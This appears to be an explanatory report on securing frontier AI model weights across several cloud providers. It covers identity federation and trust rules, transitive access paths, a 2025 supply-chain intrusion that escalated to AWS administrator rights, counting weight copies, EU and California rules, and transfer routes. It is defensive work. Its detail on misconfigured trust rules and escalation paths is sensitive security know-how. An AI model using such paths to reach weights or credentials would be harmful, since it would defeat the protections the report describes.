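In the newer method, which AWS introduced in late 2025 as outbound identity federation, AWS issues an OIDC token. The lab turns the feature on for an AWS account, and AWS gives that account its own issuer address. According to AWS's *Getting started with outbound identity federation*, a token can last from one minute to one hour, with a default of five minutes. The program chooses the token's audience when it requests the token, and by default Google Cloud expects the audience to be the full address of the lab's own registration. AWS recommends signing tokens with ES384, but Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers* lists only RS256 and ES256, so the lab has to use AWS's other option, RS256.

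The older method uses the program's ordinary AWS credentials. The program signs a request for AWS to identify whose credentials they are, then sends it to Google Cloud without the secret part of the credentials. Google Cloud forwards the request to AWS, which replies with the account number and the name of the user or role.

This older method needs no change to the AWS account, so an administrator could not tell from the account's settings that Google Cloud trusts it. It also accepts permanent AWS keys, so a key stolen from an AWS user could also give access to Google Cloud if the trust rule admits users. Google Cloud gives an example condition that admits only roles, which use temporary credentials. Under that condition, a permanent key works only if the user it belongs to can first assume one of those roles.

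Either way, the program enters Google Cloud through a *workload identity pool*. The pool gives outside identities local names that the lab can use in its policies, but it contains no accounts. Google Cloud recommends granting such an identity access to a bucket directly. The lab can instead let it act as a service account, Google's form of workload identity. The program's actions then appear in the logs under the service account. For customers who want to find out which AWS program was behind an action, Google Cloud advises turning on additional logs and matching them with those of the original identity provider.

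### From Google Cloud to AWS

To access AWS, a program running in Google Cloud gets a token for its service account and sends it to AWS. AWS checks the token against the *trust policy* of the role the program has requested and, if it matches, returns temporary credentials for that role. AWS already accepts Google as a token issuer, so the lab only has to write the policy.

The AWS policy that checks Google's tokens is easy to get wrong, as *Authenticating to AWS by using a Google Cloud service account and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* (Passing, 2021) explains. Google's tokens have an extra claim, `azp` ("authorized party"), which for a service account contains its email address. When `azp` is present, the AWS condition `aud` checks that claim instead of the audience, and a separate condition, `oaud`, checks the audience. An engineer who uses `aud` to check the audience will find that the policy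 rejects legitimate logins. Those rejections are safe, but someone in a hurry might fix them by deleting the condition.

Security depends almost entirely on identifying the right service account, because the token's audience and issuer add little protection. A service account can request a token for any audience, and Google uses the same issuer for all its customers. The lab can identify the account by its email address or by the subject claim, which is a number. If an administrator deletes an account and creates another with the same email address, the number changes. Passing saw little practical difference between the two, but the number is the better choice for access to weights, and the lab can check both.

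Since February 2026, AWS customers have also been able to check a token's Google organization number (AWS, 2026). They can do this in resource control policies as well as in trust policies. A lab can therefore set a central rule that refuses logins from other companies' Google accounts, even if one role has a careless trust policy.

### How Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave differ

Azure accepts only OIDC tokens. Johnson explained in *Using AWS Outbound Identity Federation for Azure Resources* that before AWS started issuing them, an ordinary AWS virtual machine could not log in to Azure without help from another service. Azure's trust rule for a managed identity (its usual form of workload identity) checks only the token's issuer, subject and audience. An AWS token may also include the program's organization, network and machine, but Azure's rule cannot use them. A lab that wants to admit only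 machines in its serving network therefore has to make sure, within AWS, that no other machines can get the AWS role that Azure trusts.

Oracle does more to protect the credential it returns. According to Oracle, an outside program swaps its token for an Oracle token that contains the program's public key, and must sign each later request with the matching private key. A thief who copied only the Oracle token could not use it. This kind of token lasts up to 60 minutes. In March 2026 Oracle added a second kind that allows longer sessions, according to the Oracle A-Team, which writes technical guides for Oracle's cloud customers.

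A program in Oracle's cloud needs an additional step to get access to another cloud. An internal Oracle service signs the tokens that identify Oracle machines, and Google Cloud does not accept them. The program first has to exchange its machine token for one from the lab's Oracle identity domain, which is Oracle's directory of users and applications. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* describes the same exchange for customers whose Oracle programs use OpenAI's models. The exchange gives the lab another set of rules to configure correctly and another log to read after an incident.

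To admit a workload from another cloud, the lab registers a token issuer and audience with CoreWeave. CoreWeave then creates the workload's local role directly from its token, naming the role by joining the token's issuer and subject. The role starts with no permissions. According to CoreWeave, the lab's organization access policy must name the role and allow it to create temporary keys, and must separately allow it to read a bucket. Registering the wrong issuer therefore does not by itself expose the weights.

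Each CoreWeave cluster is its own identity issuer for programs that connect to other clouds. The clusters run Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. CoreWeave's *Introduction to OIDC Workload Identity for CKS* explains that a program's identity comes from its Kubernetes service account, so anyone who can start a program under that account can log in to AWS or Google Cloud as that program. CoreWeave's roles cannot differ between clusters, so unless the lab adds restrictions inside the serving cluster, this may include engineers who only need to start programs in the cluster for experiments.

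### A trust rule that is too broad

Suppose a serving program in AWS, with the role `serve-model`, has to read weights from a Google Cloud bucket. The table compares a rule that admits any program in the AWS account with a corrected one.

| What the lab restricts | Too broad | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | The lab's production account at AWS | The same |
| Audience | The lab's registration at Google Cloud | The same |
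| Subject | Any role in the account | Only `serve-model` |
| Network | Not checked | Only the serving network |
| Who can read the bucket | Every identity in the pool | Only `serve-model` |

The issuer condition excludes every other AWS account. The audience condition excludes tokens that the serving program obtained for another service. Both rules have these conditions, so the broad one can look reasonable in a review, but it also lets a program that collects logs or runs tests in the same account read the weights.

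The corrected subject condition excludes those programs. It should require an exact match, because a rule that accepts any name beginning with `serve-model` also accepts `serve-model-test`.

The network condition excludes machines that have the right role but are on the wrong network, such as a test machine that somebody gave the `serve-model` role. It does not stop a thief who copies the credentials from a genuine serving machine. According to AWS's *Understanding token claims*, the claim gives the network where AWS delivered the credentials, which may not be where somebody is using them.

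The last condition matters because a pool may start with one program and grow as other teams connect theirs. If the permission covered the whole pool, every program added later would also get access to the weights.

The corrected rule still fails if an untrusted person can edit it, because anyone who can change how Google Cloud derives local names from tokens can make their own program appear as `serve-model`. Google Cloud recommends keeping all pools in one dedicated project that few people administer, and setting a policy that stops other projects from creating their own connections.

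Broad rules have exposed companies' cloud roles to outsiders. GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub, can log in to AWS through federation and uses one issuer address for all its customers. According to Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*, several groups of researchers found companies in 2023 whose AWS roles did not check the subject, so any GitHub user could have taken on those roles.

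AWS now refuses to create such a rule, and it returned an error when Akaike (2026), in *[Update] AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation*, tried to set one up without a subject condition. AWS still accepts a rule that admits every repository in a company, which may include hundreds that have nothing to do with the role. Customers wrote such broad rules partly because GitHub combines several facts in the subject, which made it hard to require both a particular branch and a particular deployment environment. The checks that AWS added in February 2026 let customers require both.

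### Transitive trust

A lab can review every trust rule separately and still miss a route to the weights, because trust can be transitive. If identity A can act as B, and B can act as C, an intruder who controls A can also act as C, even if no rule gives A direct access to C.

Access between workloads is easiest to see as a graph in which each identity is a point. An arrow runs from X to Y if whoever controls X can get credentials for Y or change the code that runs as Y. X can reach Z if a chain of arrows leads from X to Z.

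The example below has five clouds and a build system, the software that tests engineers' code and installs it on the lab's machines.

```
Build system --> AWS deploy role --> AWS copy job --> Google copy job --> CoreWeave weights reader
     |
     +---------> Azure deploy role <-- Oracle test program
```

The build system can install software at AWS and Azure. The AWS deploy role can update the program that runs as the AWS copy job. That job can log in to Google Cloud, where another copy job can log in to CoreWeave and read the weights.

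The six arrows in the graph show where the lab has directly granted one identity access to another. Following them gives twelve pairs in which one identity can reach another, so the lab did not directly grant half of this access. In the most serious case, the build system can reach the weights at CoreWeave in four steps. The arrows only work in one direction, so an intruder at CoreWeave cannot use them to get back to AWS, and one at Oracle can reach only Azure.

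None of the providers' consoles shows the whole path. CoreWeave's policies name the Google copy job as a trusted identity, and Google Cloud's policies name the AWS copy job. AWS shows that the deploy role trusts the build system, but not what happens after the copy job connects to Google Cloud. Tokens can show a little more of the path. If a program got into AWS by federation, AWS can include the outside identity provider's name in the tokens it issues to that program, and Google Cloud can refuse tokens that contain it. This check would not stop the intruder in the example, because the copy job is a genuine AWS program whose code the intruder has changed.

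Federation can also connect two accounts at the same provider through a different provider. AWS does not accept its own outbound tokens for federated logins to AWS. But a program in one AWS account can log in to Google Cloud, obtain a Google token, and use it to log in to a second AWS account, if the lab has allowed each step. Neither AWS account has to be configured to trust the other.

The lab has to collect the rules from every provider and compute the access paths itself. A computer can easily search the resulting graph, but deciding what counts as an arrow in it is harder. Besides trust rules, the lab has to consider permissions to create a role, edit a trust rule or deploy a program, since these can give the same access.

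### From a software package to AWS administrator

An intrusion in 2025 followed this kind of path. Google's incident responders investigated it, and Google Cloud described it without naming the victim. Google calls the intruders UNC6426, a label for a group it has not linked to any known group.

On 24 August 2025, an unknown group put malicious code into Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. An employee of the victim was using a code editor whose Nx plugin updated itself and ran the code. The code stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it publicly. It also tried to use an AI tool on the employee's computer to search for interesting files.

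Two days after the first compromise, UNC6426 began exploring the victim's GitHub account and found the credentials of a service account. A day later, it used this account to get temporary credentials for an AWS role through the victim's federation between GitHub and AWS. The role was for deploying software but could also create other roles, and UNC6426 used it to create one with full administrator rights. UNC6426 went from the stolen token to administrator rights in less than 72 hours.

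The intruders used their administrator access to read files in the victim's storage, shut down production machines and databases, and make its internal code repositories public. The victim detected the activity three days after the first compromise and quickly removed their access.

The table lists the weaknesses in order, with fixes that Google Cloud recommended.

| Weakness | Fix |
| --- | --- |
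| A package update could run code on a developer's computer | Block installation scripts, or run them in isolation |
| The stolen GitHub token gave broad access | Use tokens that expire quickly and work only for named repositories |
| The AWS role open to GitHub had too many permissions | Give it only what deployment requires |
| That role could create an administrator at any time | Remove the permission, or require a second person's approval |
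| The new administrator could reach production data | Put a perimeter around production that stolen credentials cannot cross |

Google Cloud also recommended an immediate alert whenever a build account creates an administrator, which should almost never happen.

Federation worked as designed in this case. AWS received a genuine token from a system the victim had configured it to trust. The credentials it returned were temporary, but they lasted long enough for the intruders to create something permanent. Google Cloud did not publish the victim's trust rule, so it is unclear whether a narrower one would have stopped them. A rule that accepted only a reviewed deployment procedure on the main branch would at least have made the attack harder.

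No one has publicly said that an AI lab was involved. But labs also use build systems, and theirs need to install software at every provider. If the victim had been a lab, the intruders could have stolen the weights when they read its files, and stopping them three days later would not have undone the theft.

### Replacing keys at SentinelOne

The best case for federation comes from companies that have used it to replace large numbers of keys. SentinelOne, the security company where Deochake and colleagues work, runs more than 100 Kubernetes clusters and hundreds of thousands of cloud resources across AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. It had thousands of the permanent credentials that federation can replace.

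In this design, each Kubernetes cluster issues tokens to its own programs. Each token is tied to one running copy of a program, lasts an hour, and specifies the cloud it is for, called the audience. AWS accepts a token only if both its service account and its audience exactly match the access rule. When a program in AWS needs access to Google Cloud, Google Cloud checks the program's AWS role, then lets it act as a Google service account that has no permanent key.

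By the company's own figures, the average life of a credential fell to under 60 minutes, setting up access between clouds took minutes instead of days, and checking access rules for audits took an estimated 80% less work. The paper does not explain how the company arrived at the 80%. It says the program made it possible to retire the old keys, but not that all of them have been retired. The researchers did not test whether the new system was harder to break into.

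The paper also offers a simple model of risk:

- With permanent keys, risk is proportional to the number of keys × their lifetime × the damage each could do.
- With federation, risk is proportional to the number of logins × the lifetime of each credential × the damage each could do.

Deochake and colleagues conclude from this that federation reduces risk by several orders of magnitude. The formula does not support that for a program that needs access all the time. One key that lasts a year is valid for 8,760 hours. A program that logs in every hour for a year uses 8,760 credentials valid for one hour each, so the number of credentials multiplied by their lifetime is the same. For such a program, any reduction in the formula has to come from the last term, and a lab could also have narrowed the old key's permissions.

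With federation, a thief who finds a year-old credential in a backup or an old log can't use it. The formula leaves out this large advantage. It also leaves out transitive trust, because it treats the damage from each credential as fixed, regardless of which other identities the credential can reach.

### Weighing federation against separate credentials

Replacing a permanent key with federation removes a secret that could leak, and it doesn't add a connection between clouds. If a program at AWS holds a key to Google Cloud, whoever controls the program can take the key and use it to reach Google Cloud. The main argument against federation, that it connects environments a lab would like to keep apart, therefore also applies to a copied key. When the lab needs the connection anyway, there is little reason to prefer a permanent key.

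Federation can still increase the number of connections, because engineers will probably ask for more access if it takes minutes to set up instead of days. Short-lived credentials also offer less protection when an intruder controls the program itself, because the program can request new ones.

Federation also makes each cloud depend on the systems whose tokens it accepts. Anyone who can sign tokens as a trusted issuer can impersonate any program whose identity that issuer certifies. Google Cloud warns that an attacker might not need the issuer's private key if they can tamper with the connection through which Google Cloud downloads the issuer's public keys. If a lab's AWS account trusts a CoreWeave cluster, a break-in at the CoreWeave service that signs the cluster's tokens could give the intruder access at AWS. A permanent key does not create this dependence on a token signer.

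The alternative is to keep credentials strictly separate, so that no program in one cloud can log in to another by any means. Engineers then have to manage separate logins at each provider and find another way to move data, and they may be tempted to copy keys around when this becomes inconvenient.

A lab can use federation for monitoring and ordinary software while allowing almost no outside logins to the identities that can read the weights. It also has to keep the ordinary identities from changing the sensitive ones, or the separation will not protect the weights.

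A lab can set an organization-wide AWS policy that limits which programs may request outbound tokens, according to AWS's *Controlling access with IAM policies*. This policy does not block the older route into Google Cloud, which does not use those tokens. To restrict that route, the lab has to set a Google organization policy that lists the AWS accounts its projects may trust.

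## What counts as a copy of the weights, and how many exist

A lab can write access rules only for the copies of the weights that it knows about. A forgotten copy on an old server may still have its original permissions. To keep track of its copies, the lab first has to decide what counts as one.

A full copy is a set of stored or loaded data from which someone can recover the complete weights without another secret, such as a decryption key. The data may be in one file or spread across many chips.

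### Hard cases for the definition

A backup is a full copy of the weights, and it can outlast the original because backup systems exist to preserve files that someone deletes.

Serving programs often cache the weights on a server's disk so that they can start faster next time, and this cache is also a full copy. The lab can easily overlook it because the policies on the weights bucket do not apply to the server's disk, and reads of the cache do not appear in the bucket's log.

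When a model's weights are loaded in accelerator memory, the chips that hold parts of them together hold a full copy. This copy disappears when the machines lose power, and a thief ordinarily needs control of the running machines to read it.

An old checkpoint is a complete set of weights for an earlier version of the model. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be almost as capable as the finished model. One saved before the lab trained the model to refuse dangerous requests may be more useful to a criminal than the finished model.

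An encrypted file counts as a full copy only for someone who can decrypt it. Cloud storage services usually decrypt a file automatically for any identity that has permission to read it and use its key. A thief with the serving program's login therefore has a full copy, while someone who steals the disk from the data center has only unreadable data. NVIDIA has published a design in which a lab delivers its model encrypted to a customer's machines, where attestation verifies the hardware and software. Until a machine has the key, the file on it is not a full copy. A thief could keep the file and steal the key later, so the lab should still track it.

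A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), which is usually too much for one AI chip, so the serving software divides it among several. With eight chips, each holds a shard of 125 gigabytes (GB). A shard may be worth stealing even though it is not a full copy. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many specialized parts. RAND (2024) warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from as little as 25% of such a model.

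"The complete weights" has to include any complete set of numbers that runs the model at close to its full ability. A strict reading of the definition would exclude compressed versions, because rounding each weight to four bits discards information and nobody can recover the original numbers. But RAND pointed out that 4-bit versions of models still perform fairly well, so it would make little sense to leave them out. A version built for a particular chip, such as Amazon's Trainium, also counts. It contains much the same numbers in a different arrangement, and a thief can convert them with some work, without needing any secret information.

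Compression and splitting can also be combined. At four bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model shrinks to 500 GB, so a quarter of it takes up 125 GB. RAND advises labs to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its size in memory, which here means 100 GB or less. A lab can count its full copies to plan its security, but an alarm that goes off only after a full terabyte has left would come too late.

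### An illustrative count

Suppose a lab serves this 1 TB model from four providers, with five regions at each. A region is a group of data centers in one area. Every region has one stored file, one disk cache that its machines share, and 50 replicas (running instances of the model).

| Kind of copy | Per region | In 20 regions | Can the lab do without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored file | 1 | 20 | Mostly; one per provider could be enough |
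| Disk cache | 1 | 20 | Yes, if it accepts slower starts |
| Loaded replica | 50 | 1,000 | No; the number depends on demand |

That makes 1,040 full copies. The total depends heavily on whether replicas share caches. If each replica had its own, there would be 1,000 caches and 2,020 copies in total. Storage services also keep redundant data in case a disk fails, and the lab cannot see or count this data.

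The caches are the easiest copies to remove. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, a replica needs at least 80 seconds to fetch 1 TB from storage. This is tolerable for one replica, but if all 50 in a region restarted after an outage and shared that connection, loading them would take more than an hour. A new replica could instead get the weights from the memory of one that is already running, though this does not help when the whole region has gone down. The lab could also keep the cache but encrypt it with a key that exists only in memory. After a restart, when the lab needs the cache most, the machine could not read it unless another system supplied the key again.

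The lab could reduce the stored files from 20 to four by having all the regions at each provider read from one bucket. It could also keep a single file for all four providers, but every new replica would then depend on that one location, and the weights would cross between providers far more often.

Serving does require the loaded copies, though the lab can reduce their number somewhat by spreading each replica over more chips so that it serves more users. But if the lab needs 1,000 replicas to meet demand, removing every cache and 16 of the stored files still leaves 1,004 copies. This eliminates 90% of the copies on disk but only about 3% of the total.

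The example covers only the machines that serve the model to the public. RAND also considered training, research, a lab's internal use of its models, and models that run on a customer's own premises. Training can add the most files. A run that saved a checkpoint every four hours for 90 days would leave 540 checkpoints if the lab deleted none. The lab can delete most of these once it no longer needs them to recover from a failure or study how the model developed.

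### Why more providers mean more copies

Twenty regions at a single provider would also give 1,040 copies under these assumptions. Using several providers makes a difference when the lab tries to reduce the number of copies or leaves a provider.

A lab with one provider can store one weight file and let all its regions read it within the same cloud organization. With four providers it needs four files, unless it fetches the weights from another provider's cloud whenever a replica starts.

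Different chips also need the weights in different formats. The lab may keep the weights in a general format and convert them for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs. Each conversion program has to read the complete weights, and the engineers who test the result may want their own copy. A lab that uses several providers to survive an outage also needs backups at more than one of them. If each of four providers stores the general file, a version converted for its chips and a backup, the lab has 12 files, compared with three if it used one provider and one kind of chip.

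In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and AWS. To run its own models on those companies' machines, OpenAI has to put copies of the weights there too.

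Deletion is harder to confirm when a lab ends its contract with a provider than when it only closes one region, because the lab may then lose its account, its logs and its commercial influence over the provider. When the lab deletes a file, the storage system may only mark the space as free and overwrite it later. Other copies may remain in the provider's backups or on the disks of servers the lab has returned. The lab usually has to rely on the provider's word that no copies are left.

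A lab can best prepare to leave a cloud provider by encrypting every stored file, cache and backup there from the start, using keys that it controls outside that provider. When the lab leaves, it destroys the keys, which makes any remaining encrypted copies unreadable. This does not work for a cache that a program once saved unencrypted, or if someone has kept a copy of the key.

### What "centralize" can mean

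RAND's main advice on copies of the weights is to centralize all of them on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. RAND called this "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". Its study, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, sorted security measures into five levels. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Centralization is already part of SL2, which should stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets.

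At SL2, researchers may still make untracked copies of the weights, but the lab's rules apply to those copies too. The lab must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

SL3, which is meant to stop organized criminals and insiders, is much stricter. The weights may exist only in "a small number of centrally managed locations", and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new full copy. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make one.

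Keeping the weights in a small number of locations is hard to reconcile with having copies in 20 regions at four companies. But RAND allows separate copies for training, research and production. At SL4, which is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading states, it explicitly allows several protected setups, each with its own copy and ranging in size from one device to a data center. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolation this requires, though a more specialized service might.

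For a model that serves the public, centralization therefore has to mean central control over copying. One team decides where copies may exist, all locations meet the same minimum rules, and nobody in a region can add a copy on their own. Executives cannot approve each replica individually, because replicas start and stop with demand. RAND's rule lets one approval cover a fixed number of copies. Executives could approve up to 60 replicas in a region, for example, and let the software that assigns jobs start and stop them within that limit.

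A lab can centralize weights in a more literal sense if it uses the model only internally. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, proposed keeping all systems with direct access to the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single facility, though the lab's wider secure network can connect many facilities. If a transfer out of an enclave exceeds a set bandwidth limit, the lab has to carry the data on encrypted physical media. They acknowledged that this rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Their draft covers development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections, so it does not show how to serve a model to the public.

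RAND's 2024 study also made an exception for production when it called for complete isolation at SL5. For production, RAND proposed tamperproof hardware that could run the model but never output the weights, and said this hardware still needed development. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built facilities for running trained models at SL5, using one-way data links and mathematically verified components. RAND concluded that these facilities could be built with proven technology, but recommended them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their connectivity is limited, their software is fixed and few people can enter. They would not replace the 20 regions in the example, but a lab could keep its most capable unreleased model under much stricter rules than the models it sells.

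### Counting copies or counting security regimes

Counting copies may seem pointless if serving requires about 1,000 of them anyway. The alternative is to count security regimes, which are groups of copies that share the same policies, software and administrators.

A thief needs only one copy. If 50 replicas run the same software under the same rules, a flaw that exposes one probably exposes all of them. Adding another identical replica therefore changes little, while adding a provider with different policies and chips creates a new set of possible mistakes. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 made this argument in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* about labs that use Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, since each chip has a different security architecture. RAND also warns that a thief can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system if "additional (less secure) copies of the weights exist".

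If a researcher puts one copy on an experimental server with weak access rules, the total rises only from 1,040 to 1,041, but the lab now has a new set of access rules that may be its weakest.

Each provider's security regime also needs people to run it. If each of four providers needed eight specialist administrators with access to the weights, 32 people would have access before counting any researchers. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a number as low as the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

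Copies under the same rules can still fail separately. One server may miss a security update, or a technician may throw away one disk without erasing it. Each building also has its own guards and maintenance staff. More copies create more chances for such local accidents. An unauthorized copy is also harder to notice among 1,000 than among ten.

It is also hard to say how many regimes a lab has. In the example, stored files, caches and loaded weights are each under different controls even at the same provider, so counting them separately across the four providers gives 12 regimes. But if one build system can install software at all four providers, an intruder who controls it can get around much of the separation between them.

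For replicas, the number of regimes seems a better guide than the number of copies, because the lab can standardize how replicas run but cannot do without them. For files on disk, the number of copies matters too, because each file holds the whole model in one place and remains until someone deletes it. Many of these files are kept only for convenience. A lab choosing where to start would do better to delete one poorly protected research copy than to shut down 100 well-protected replicas.

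### A location register

A location register is a list of every copy and where it is. An entry for one of the stored files in the example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Model A, version 3 |
| Form | One byte per weight, built for Trainium |
| Location | AWS, serving account, one named region and bucket |
| State | Stored file, 1 TB |
| Decryption key | In a separate account that the security team controls |
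| Approval | Two named people, with the date |
| End date | 30 days after version 4 replaces it |
| Proof of deletion | Blank until the lab deletes the file |

Replicas change too quickly for the lab to list each one this way. It can instead record each group of replicas with its location and the maximum number approved, and have the software that starts them report the current number.

A register that depends on people remembering to fill it in will soon be out of date, so the lab has to compare it with the files actually stored at each provider. It can search for exact copies using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. But compressing, converting or encrypting a file changes its hash, so the lab also has to look for unusually large files that nobody can explain.

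Storage logs provide another check. If the logs show 51 complete reads of the weights file and the register accounts for only 50, the lab has to find out where the data from the other read went. This check works only if the lab has turned on read logging at every provider, and it misses copies made from a cache or a machine's memory.

A thief could use the register to find every copy and see which ones are oldest, so the lab has to restrict access to it about as carefully as access to the weights.

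### What the law requires

The European Union comes close to requiring such a register. Its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

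Companies that sign the chapter *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to accounting for all stored copies of unreleased model parameters (weights). The listed method is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that store them. The lab in the example would have to list its 20 stored files and 20 caches, but probably not its 1,000 loaded replicas, since the Code deals with weights in use separately.

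The Code also lists encryption for weights in storage and in transit, alerts when someone copies them to a device the company does not manage, and decryption only into memory that does not persist. A decrypted cache on a server's disk would conflict with the last measure. Companies can use alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but they have to justify them in a report to the EU's AI Office. The Code sets no maximum number of copies.

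These duties continue until the lab publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it stops offering the model or cancels a cloud contract. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available. As open models improve, more of a lab's old checkpoints will become exempt, although the lab may still want to keep them secret for commercial reasons.

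California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires less detail. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer. The law does not require a register, limit the number of copies or specify how to delete them. But a company that promises a register in its framework must keep one.

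California's law does not define "unreleased", so it is not entirely clear whether the word covers models that customers can already use. It most naturally refers to weights that the company has not made public, which would include those of a model it serves from its own machines. But the law also uses "release date" for when a company makes a model available, so a company could argue that the duty ends then. The EU's Code explicitly covers models that customers can already use, since its security duties last until the weights are public.

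The EU's Code requires a company to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. California gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A lab that discovered its weights had been stolen, but had no sign yet that anyone had used them to cause harm, would not have to report the theft under that provision.

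## Moving weights between providers

If a lab keeps a copy of its weights at each of four providers, at least three of those copies came from another company's cloud. A thief could also use the connection that moves the weights to a new provider, and the faster it is, the less time the lab has to notice a theft. How fast the connection has to be depends on why the lab is moving the weights.

### Release, failover and training

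A model release requires the simplest kind of transfer. The lab finishes the model at one provider and sends the weights once to each of the others, which copy them between their own regions. The lab usually knows the release date in advance, so a slow connection is enough. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), about the speed of a home connection, 1 TB takes 22 hours.

Failover means sending users' requests to a second provider when the first has an outage. If the second provider already has the weights, the lab doesn't have to transfer them during the outage. Otherwise, the lab has to copy them quickly from a location that still works, which takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Keeping a standby copy is probably safer than keeping a fast link, because the lab can encrypt the copy and hold the key at a third location until an outage, whereas an intruder could use the link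 on any day.

Moving weights between providers is hardest during reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The next attempts should come from the adjusted model, so the machines that generate them repeatedly need new weights. Generating attempts can also take far more hardware than training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generating attempts. A lab that is short of chips may have to rent the machines that generate attempts from a different company.

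Cursor, which makes a coding tool, moved weights between providers while training its model Composer 2. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Fireworks AI generated the model's attempts at training tasks on clusters in the US and Europe. After every training step, Cursor's machines uploaded the changes in the weights to a shared bucket on S3, AWS's file storage. Each cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the new weights without any direct connection to the training machines.

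*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite design. The trainer sends the weights straight from its GPUs to those of the generating machines over a fast network they share. This leaves no file in an intermediate bucket for someone to steal, but all the machines have to be on that network. Updates can then be fast. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cites a tool from the Chinese lab Moonshot that updates a trillion-parameter model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds.

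### Internet, private link or hard drive

When weights are sent over the public internet, the sending program encrypts the file with TLS, the protocol that secures websites. The network companies that carry the traffic can see which addresses are communicating and how much data they exchange, and they can block the transfer, but they can't read the weights or change them without being detected.

A private link connects two providers' networks directly. By the end of August 2026, AWS (2026) offered links to Google Cloud and Oracle as finished products and a link to Azure as a preview. Microsoft plans up to 100 Gbit/s on the Azure link and advertises it for AI training and inference. Google Cloud offers the AWS link at 1 to 100 Gbit/s and sets it up in minutes. Customers who need more bandwidth can order a dedicated physical connection, which takes one to four weeks. Google Cloud's *Cross-Cloud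 Interconnect overview* lists these connections at up to 400 Gbit/s to AWS and Oracle and up to 100 Gbit/s to Azure. CoreWeave has announced a private link to Google Cloud, starting with a private preview.

"Private" here means only that the traffic stays off the public internet. Most of these links use MACsec, which encrypts data between two neighboring routers. The router at the far end decrypts the data, and its protection then depends on how the receiving provider secures its own network. AWS tells customers to check this themselves, because each provider manages encryption separately on its own backbone. Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* says that MACsec does not encrypt data in transit within Google's network, and recommends adding the encryption protocols TLS and IPsec.

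Oracle engineers described dedicated connections to clouds as "mostly unencrypted", with MACsec available in some cases. An Oracle tutorial shows customers how to add IPsec on the link to Azure. The AWS link to Google is stricter because its routers pass customer traffic only while the encryption session is active, according to the AWS preview user guide (2026).

| Route | Who carries the data | What the route's own encryption covers |
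| --- | --- | --- |
| Public internet with TLS | Network companies and both providers | The whole trip between the sending program and the receiving service |
| Private link with MACsec | Both providers | The connection between their routers |
| Encrypted drive | A courier and staff at both ends | The whole trip, if the key travels separately |

A private link encrypted only with MACsec protects less of the trip than TLS over the public internet, so a lab should use TLS on both kinds of connection. But if the lab uploads to a bucket, TLS ends at the provider's storage service, which receives the file in readable form before encrypting it for storage. To keep the service from reading the file, the lab has to encrypt it before sending it and release the key only to the program that will load the weights.

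An attacker might also change the weights, for example to plant a hidden behavior in the model. On every route, the lab can sign the file's hash, and the program at the destination can refuse to load any file whose hash doesn't match.

A private link also connects more than the two programs that need it. According to AWS, when a customer links AWS to Google Cloud, the two networks automatically exchange routes. A lab that sets up the link only to send weights to a serving cluster therefore also gives that cluster a path back, unless a firewall blocks it. Cursor's shared bucket avoids this, but anyone who gets a login that can read the bucket can download every change.

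An administrator at one cloud cannot create the AWS–Google link alone, because someone has to accept it at the other cloud with an activation key. Customers can raise the speed of an existing link without rebuilding it, so the speed a lab has bought does little to limit theft unless a guardrail policy stops administrators from increasing it.

The last route is to copy the weights onto an encrypted drive and send it by courier. A 1 TB drive that arrives a day later matches a steady transfer rate of 93 Mbit/s, and a case holding 100 TB matches more than 9 Gbit/s. A courier can lose or steal the drive, but the data is unreadable without the key. The delay hardly matters for a planned release but rules the method out for updates every few minutes.

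### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave an environment in a given time. It makes weights harder to steal because an intruder who has defeated every access rule still has to transfer a terabyte of data out.

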